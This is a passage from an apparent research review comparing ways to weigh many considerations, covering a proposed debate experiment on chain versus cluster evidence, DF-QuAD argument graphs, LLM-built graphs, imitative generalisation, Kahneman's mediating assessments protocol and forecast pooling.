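In the cluster version, nine independent findings each point to the right answer two times out of three, so a reader who goes by the majority is right about 86% of the time. In the chain version, the drug works only if nine steps all hold. Half the cases have nine sound steps, and the other half have exactly one faulty step. Each step has a test report, which is always clean for a sound step and reveals the fault in a faulty step 71% of the time. Someone who reads all nine reports is also right about 86% of the time, because they get every sound case right and 71% of the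 faulty ones.

Both versions are therefore equally hard for a perfect reader, but the information is spread differently. A reader who sees one random item will be right 67% of the time with the cluster but only 54% with the chain. A debater can remove the chain's disadvantage by pointing to the faulty step. The cluster has no equivalent item, so the debaters have to show how the findings add up.

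The experimenters would assign judges at random to four groups. For each version, the chain and the cluster, one group would read all the evidence and another would see only a debate of the same length about it. Suppose judges who see the debate are 3 percentage points less accurate than readers on the chain and 13 points less accurate on the cluster. The loss of accuracy would then be 10 points larger on the cluster. If accuracy is around 80%, the experiment would need roughly 500 independent judgements per group, or 2,000 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large. Further groups could test factored cognition by giving each item to a different person and having someone else combine the replies.

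A second stage could test tacit judgement. The findings would now differ in reliability, and the debaters would learn how much weight to give each kind by studying hundreds of past cases that the judge never sees. In half the debates, they could show the judge how often each kind of finding had been right. In the other half, they would have to defend their weights without that record. If debate failed only when the record was withheld, the likely cause would be that the debaters could not justify their weights, since the cluster of findings would be the same in both conditions.

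Invented cases leave out much of what makes real clusters hard, such as deciding which findings are relevant and noticing that two of them share a source. Forecasting questions would be more realistic, and their answers eventually become known. Independent readers could record in advance whether the best case for each forecast is a chain, a decisive fact or a cluster. The comparison would be less controlled, because questions best answered with a cluster may also be harder in other ways. An easier first step would be to classify the 121 COVID-19 claims the same way and reanalyse the existing debates, since Rahman and colleagues have released their data.

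## Methods designed to weigh many considerations

A debate leaves the final weighing to a judge, or to a rule that both sides accept in advance. Other methods make the weighing a step that people can inspect or a computer can learn from past cases. They include weighted argument graphs, a proposal called imitative generalisation, structured scoring by committees, and pooling independent forecasts.

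### Weighted argument graphs

A weighted argument graph records which claims support or attack one another. Each claim starts with a score between 0 and 1 for how strong it seems on its own. A formula then adjusts each score for the claims that support or attack it, starting from the outermost claims and ending with the main one. Researchers call this a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework, "bipolar" because claims can support as well as attack one another.

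A common formula, DF-QuAD, has two steps:

1. Combine the supporters by subtracting each one's strength from 1, multiplying the results and subtracting the product from 1. Supporters of 0.6 and 0.5 give 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Combine the attackers in the same way.
2. Find the difference between the two totals. If support is greater, the claim moves that fraction of the way from its starting score to 1. If attack is greater, it moves that fraction of the way to 0.

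Suppose the main claim is that the blood-pressure drug lowers mortality, and it starts at 0.5.

| Argument | Role | Starting score |
|---|---|---|
| Small trials found fewer deaths | Supports the claim | 0.6 |
| Hospital records show fewer deaths among patients who took the drug | Supports the claim | 0.5 |
| A trial in older patients found slightly more deaths | Attacks the claim | 0.4 |
| Doctors mostly prescribed the drug to healthier patients | Attacks the hospital records | 0.8 |

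The last argument cuts the strength of the hospital records by 80%, from 0.5 to 0.1. The combined support is then 1 − 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.64, which exceeds the attack of 0.4 by 0.24. The claim therefore moves 24% of the way from 0.5 to 1 and ends at 0.62. Without the last argument it would have reached 0.70. The graph shows which arguments undercut a piece of evidence and which rebut the claim itself.

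These strengths are not probabilities, and DF-QuAD handles large clusters badly. For example, if one supporter alone would move the claim from 0.5 to 0.67, as a likelihood ratio of 2 would, and attackers are equally strong, then seven supporters and two attackers bring the claim only to 0.69. Multiplying likelihood ratios gives 0.97. DF-QuAD's result is lower because combined support can never exceed 1, so the later supporters add very little, while the two attackers keep most of their effect. The quadratic energy formula instead subtracts the sum of the attackers' strengths from the sum of the supporters'. If the result, z, is positive, the claim moves z²/(1 + z²) of the way to 1. With scores set so that one supporter again moves the claim to 0.67, the same seven supporters and two attackers bring it to 0.96, so the choice of formula can matter more than any single argument.

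Neither formula notices overlap. If someone lists the small trials twice in different words, DF-QuAD raises the drug's score from 0.62 to 0.73.

### Graphs built by language models

In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (2024), Freedman, Dejl and colleagues had language models build such graphs. A model wrote one argument for a claim and one against it, and sometimes wrote arguments for and against each of those. The same model then scored every argument, and the system called the claim true if the claim's final strength was above 0.5.

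The graphs were about as accurate as ordinary step-by-step prompting, but much of that accuracy came from the claim's starting score. On 500 medical claims, GPT-4o was right 85% of the time when asked directly. With one argument on each side, the graph was right 83% of the time if the claim started at the model's confidence in it, and 74% if it started at a neutral 0.5.

The method's main attraction is that a user can dispute a particular score. In one example, a user noticed bad reasoning in an attacking argument and lowered its score from 0.9 to 0.5, which corrected the verdict from false to true. Freedman and colleagues also prove that under DF-QuAD, raising the score of an argument for the claim never lowers the claim's final strength. But the user still can't see why the model assigned 0.9, or which arguments it omitted. *MArgE* (2025) partly addresses the second problem by combining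 arguments from several models.

The original design has done less well in later tests. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) compared several methods on 2,186 yes-or-no questions about debates, court cases and online discussions. Its own method uses a graph of arguments written from each speaker's point of view. The method scores each argument's soundness separately from its relevance, and takes the claim's starting score from a "decision model", which gives probabilities for a fixed set of answers.

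| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Language model, asked directly | 74.4% |
| Decision model, asked directly | 77.0% |
| The 2024 graph method | 64.6% |
| New graph | 78.4% |
| New graph with a neutral starting score | 74.8% |
| Language model reads the new graph and weighs it by feel | 75.1% |

The last row is the most relevant to cluster thinking. The language model had the same arguments, scores and starting probability as the formula but did about three points worse, much as Dawes's judges did worse than simple formulas. However, the arguments added only 1.4 points to what the decision model achieved alone, and they helped most when that model was unsure. When it was at least 80% confident, the graph corrected 25 errors and introduced 33. Many of the questions are also about who won a debate or changed someone's mind, so a good score shows skill at predicting persuasion more than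 at finding the truth.

Formulas did worse on fact-checking. An earlier graph method called ArgRAG was right on 62% of claims in one dataset when given ten retrieved passages per claim, while a language model that simply read the passages was right on 78%.

A computer can also learn the scores. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, trained a small model to score arguments so that the formula's verdicts matched known answers. On 750 new claims that were true, false or uncertain, accuracy rose from 58.5% with untrained scores to 67.7% with trained ones, compared with 65.9% for a model trained to give verdicts directly. On a second set of 1,746 real-world claims, averaged across the three verdicts, untrained scores reached 40.6%, the best trained scores reached 47.1% and the best direct method reached 48.5%.

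The most accurate scores looked less sensible than some others. Freedman and colleagues had GPT-5 write sets of arguments in descending order of quality, then checked whether the scores followed that order. Untrained scores had a correlation of 0.88 with the order, while the scores that achieved 67.7% accuracy had a correlation of only 0.71. Extra training to follow the order and to score paraphrases alike raised the correlation to 0.92, but it cut accuracy on the first set of claims to 58.4% and hardly changed accuracy on the second. GPT-5 may have misjudged the arguments' quality, but correcting learned weights because they look odd could still make the verdicts worse.

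These trained graphs have a single layer, so arguments bear only on the main claim. They could not represent the point about healthier patients as an attack on the hospital records.

### Imitative generalisation

Christiano and Barnes proposed imitative generalisation for knowledge that a model has absorbed from patterns in data, which debate handles poorly. On the podcast AXRP, Barnes describes a model that relies on a rule of thumb because the rule worked on all the data the model has seen. A judge would have to go through the data to check this, and can't do that every time such a rule comes up.

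The proposal is to go through the data once, looking for background assumptions that people can read. Barnes sets out a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*:

1. A computer proposes a set of assumptions.
2. People judge how plausible the assumptions are in themselves.
3. People judge how probable each known answer would be if the assumptions were true.
4. The computer combines these judgements into a score and searches for the assumptions that score highest.
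5. People use the winning assumptions to answer new questions, and a model learns to imitate their answers.

People could not judge every candidate by hand, so other models learn to imitate their judgements in steps 2 and 3. The score follows Bayes's rule by adding the logarithm of the assumptions' plausibility to the logarithms of the probabilities of the known answers under those assumptions.

In Barnes's example, people who don't know dog breeds are shown labelled photographs and have to label new ones. Every husky in the labelled photographs is standing on snow, but some in the new ones are on grass. The rule "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" fits the labelled photographs no better than "a husky is any picture with white pixels in the lower half". People find the first rule far more plausible, so they use it and can recognise huskies on grass.

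Data can also outweigh a person's initial judgment. Suppose a judge has to decide how strongly a successful animal study suggests that a drug will save patients. One assumption is that half of the drugs that succeed in animals go on to save patients, and the other is that 5% do. At first, the judge finds the 50% assumption ten times as plausible. But of 20 past drugs that succeeded in animals, only one saved patients. That record is about 20,000 times as probable under the 5% assumption, which makes that assumption nearly 2,000 times as plausible overall. The judge now has an explicit weight for animal studies, supported by a record, where before there was only an expert's feel for the subject.

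The assumptions could also cover overlap. For example, one assumption could be that two findings from the same patients count for little more than one. That assumption would score higher than counting both in full if it predicted past results better.

Imitative generalisation has serious unsolved problems, and Barnes calls it more of a research proposal than an algorithm. A text containing everything a model has learned might be too long to read, so people might need amplification or debate to help them use it. Its parts may also interact, so people could not judge the plausibility of each line separately. Searching over long texts is hard because small changes in wording do not indicate which further changes would improve the text.

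Barnes thinks the biggest problem with using text is that words may convey some knowledge inefficiently. A blind person labelling photographs from written instructions would have to work through each image pixel by pixel. One alternative is to give people a neural network with notes on what its parts detect, such as ears or fluffy coats, and have them judge whether the notes fit the network's structure. If a part labelled "husky" responded to snow and ignored ears, tail and coat, they could reject the label. Nobody yet knows whether such notes could make everything in a large network understandable.

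### Scoring factors before deciding

The mediating assessments protocol is a procedure organisations can use to structure a judgement without any AI system. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, with Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony, described it in 2019 in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review. It draws on research into hiring and treats a company's options like job candidates. Principus, in a summary of the article, lists three core elements: people define the assessments in advance, use facts to make each one independently of the others, and reach a final evaluation only when all of them are complete.

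Suppose a company is considering buying a software firm. In an ordinary meeting, an impressive product demonstration might lead everyone to read the accounts generously. Under the protocol, the company first decides to assess the product, the finances and the staff. Different people examine each and record a score before they discuss the purchase. The product might score well above those of firms the company has bought before, and the finances and staff somewhat below. The directors then decide with all three scores in front of them.

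The directors still use intuition, but later in the process. Kahneman said in an interview published by NZ Herald that an essential purpose of the protocol is to "delay intuition". The protocol suits cases where experienced people weigh factors better than they can explain, because nobody has to write down a formula. Without a formula, though, the protocol doesn't determine how much a brilliant product should count against weak finances, so two boards with identical scores can reach opposite decisions.

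Kahneman and Sibony explain that they designed the method mainly to reduce noise, meaning random variation between judgements, in a passage from their book *Noise* that appears online as *The Mediating Assessments Protocol*. Independent scoring prevents one person's first impression from spreading to every factor, but it does not correct an error that all the assessors share, such as optimism about the whole software industry. The Uncertainty Project's guide, also titled *The Mediating Assessments Protocol*, recommends assessments that take different, unrelated perspectives. That reduces double counting, but the people choosing the factors have to recognise an overlap before anyone has studied the case.

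Scores introduce noise of their own. *exploring noise in charity evaluations*, a forum post on applying these ideas to charities, points out that people with similar opinions may use a rating scale differently. Two assessors who both think a charity is well run may give it 6 and 9 out of 10. Comparing the charity with the same few familiar examples would help them give the numbers the same meaning. The post also recommends factors that are easier to assess than the final result. For example, it is easier to check whether a charity has published its accounts than to estimate how much good it will do over the next thousand years.

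The research on structured professional judgement indirectly supports this approach. However, the assessors in those studies were predicting a known kind of event, whereas a company may face a particular strategic decision only once.

### Pooling forecasts and model runs

Pooling combines verdicts from several people or models, even when their reasons differ. Suppose two forecasters each give probabilities for two events, both of which happen. The first says 90% and 50%, and the second says 50% and 90%. The Brier score is the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Each forecaster scores 0.13. Averaging their forecasts gives 70% for both events and a score of 0.09. If both had said 90% and 50%, averaging would have left the score at 0.13.

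In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested whether two weaker models could together match a stronger one. They used forecasts by 70 models on questions that had since been resolved, and divided the models into 16 overlapping groups. In each group, they combined the forecasts of pairs of models that were less accurate than the best one. They fitted the weights given to each model's forecasts on about half the questions and tested them on the rest.

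| | Fitted weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Groups where some pair matched or beat the best model | 11 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Pairs that matched or beat the best model | 28% | 6% |
| Pairs at least as good as both of their members | 96% | 66% |

The first row overstates the benefit of pooling, because Peng and colleagues identified the successful pairs from the test results. With about 70 pairs per group on average, a few might succeed by luck, and a user would not know in advance which to choose. The other rows are better evidence that fitted weights help. Equal weights often beat fitted ones in the studies Dawes reviewed, but here the computer had to learn only two weights and had hundreds of answers to learn from. The fitted weights also did not have to add up to 1, so they could correct models that tended to give probabilities that were too high, but Peng and colleagues found that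 such corrections to individual models did not generally explain the improvement.

Adding more models gave little further benefit. Some combination matched or beat the best model in 12 groups of three, and in 11 groups of four or five. A likely reason is that the models' forecasts overlap. Peng and colleagues cite Aitchison and colleagues (2026), who showed that the strongest models' forecasts can be highly correlated, so a weaker but different model may contribute more than another strong one.

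In *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) deliberately varied the evidence they gave to three copies of a model. They used up to 30 documents about each of 375 prediction-market questions. All three copies saw the half most relevant to the question, and each saw a different share of the rest. The copies made forecasts, read one another's reasons and forecast again.

| Version | Brier score | Accuracy |
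|---|---|---|
| Documents split, reasons shared | 0.178 | 77.9% |
| Every copy sees all the documents | 0.193 | 75.7% |
| Copies share forecasts but not reasons | 0.211 | 70.4% |
| No second forecast | 0.206 | 74.1% |
| Three rounds instead of two | 0.196 | 75.7% |

Li and colleagues conclude that diverse information is the key to useful discussion, but their figures are stronger evidence for the value of sharing reasons. Three runs of the full method averaged 0.189, with a standard deviation of 0.009, so the gap between splitting the documents and giving every copy the same ones could easily be chance. Splitting also can't remove all overlap. In their simplified model, sharing half the documents leaves a correlation of 0.5 between the copies' errors, so three copies are worth only about 1.5 independent ones. That estimate leaves out mistakes the copies share because they are the same model.

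Two methods attach reasons to forecasts, which a pooled probability such as 70% does not show on its own. *Forecasting Argumentation Frameworks* (Irwin, Rago and Toni, 2022) describes a system in which forecasters argue for and against raising or lowering a proposed probability. The system flags forecasts that do not fit the forecaster's own view of the arguments, then combines the others. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) introduces AuditForecast, in which an AI agent derives a starting probability from data, then adjusts it for one factor at a time. A reader can dispute the starting figure or any adjustment, although separate adjustments can still count the same fact twice.

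### Four tests

| Method | Who chooses the considerations? | Who sets the weights? | What happens to overlap? | Can an outsider find an error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted argument graph | Usually a language model | A model scores the arguments and a fixed formula combines them | Repeated arguments count again | Yes, in a listed argument, but not easily in a learned score |
| Imitative generalisation | A computer searches for assumptions that people can read | People's sense of plausibility, combined with past data | The assumptions can allow for it | In principle, if the assumptions are short and clear enough |
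| Mediating assessments | Decision-makers, in advance | Decision-makers, by judgement at the end | They try to choose distinct factors | Yes, in a factor's score, but not easily in the final weighing |
| Pooling | Each forecaster, often without listing them | Equal weights, or weights fitted to past results | Fitted weights allow for some of it | Over many forecasts, but rarely in a single one |

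None of the four methods reliably reveals a missing consideration. An outsider who knows of an unpublished trial can add it to a graph or ask a committee to reconsider, but nobody could tell from the existing scores that the trial was missing. Pooling forecasts helps somewhat, because one forecaster may know what another has missed. But averaging can dilute that forecaster's knowledge, which is a reason to share explanations before combining the numbers.

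Combining the methods can also offset their individual weaknesses. A committee could choose the factors, have several models score them independently, and set the weights from past cases where enough exist. It would then have to justify any departure from the weighted result, and later readers could check whether its departures had usually been right.

### When no outcome arrives

Several of these methods can produce an answer even when no outcome will ever be observed. A committee can score its factors, a model can build a graph with untrained scores, and anyone can average forecasts with equal weights. People can still find false statements, duplicated evidence and arithmetic mistakes, but they can't find out whether the weights were right.

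Freedman and colleagues' test with paraphrases can find faults in a scorer without known answers, since a score clearly shouldn't change when someone rewords an argument. But passing the test is little evidence that the scores are accurate. Giving every argument a score of 0.5 is perfectly consistent, yet in their experiment it produced the right verdict on only 55.5% of the first set of claims. Agreement between copies of one model is also little evidence of accuracy.

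Trained graphs, fitted pools and imitative generalisation all need known answers, but these can come from other questions. A judge can use results from old drugs to learn how much to trust animal studies, then apply that weight to a new drug before anyone has run a large trial. This works only if the new case resembles the old ones in the ways that matter. Of the three methods, only imitative generalisation has people examine the assumptions carried over from the old cases to the new one. In the husky example, people could not tell from the labelled photographs whether snow mattered, so the answer depended on what they found plausible. On a less familiar question, they might misjudge what is plausible and have no counterexample, such as a photograph of a husky on grass, to correct them.

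The donor choosing between vaccination and space colonization could base some of the weights on past cases, such as how often research charities meet their stated goals or how well expert opinion has predicted which projects succeed. But no past cases show how much weight to give an estimate of the value of all future life in space, so critics could dispute the weight the donor chose but couldn't test it.
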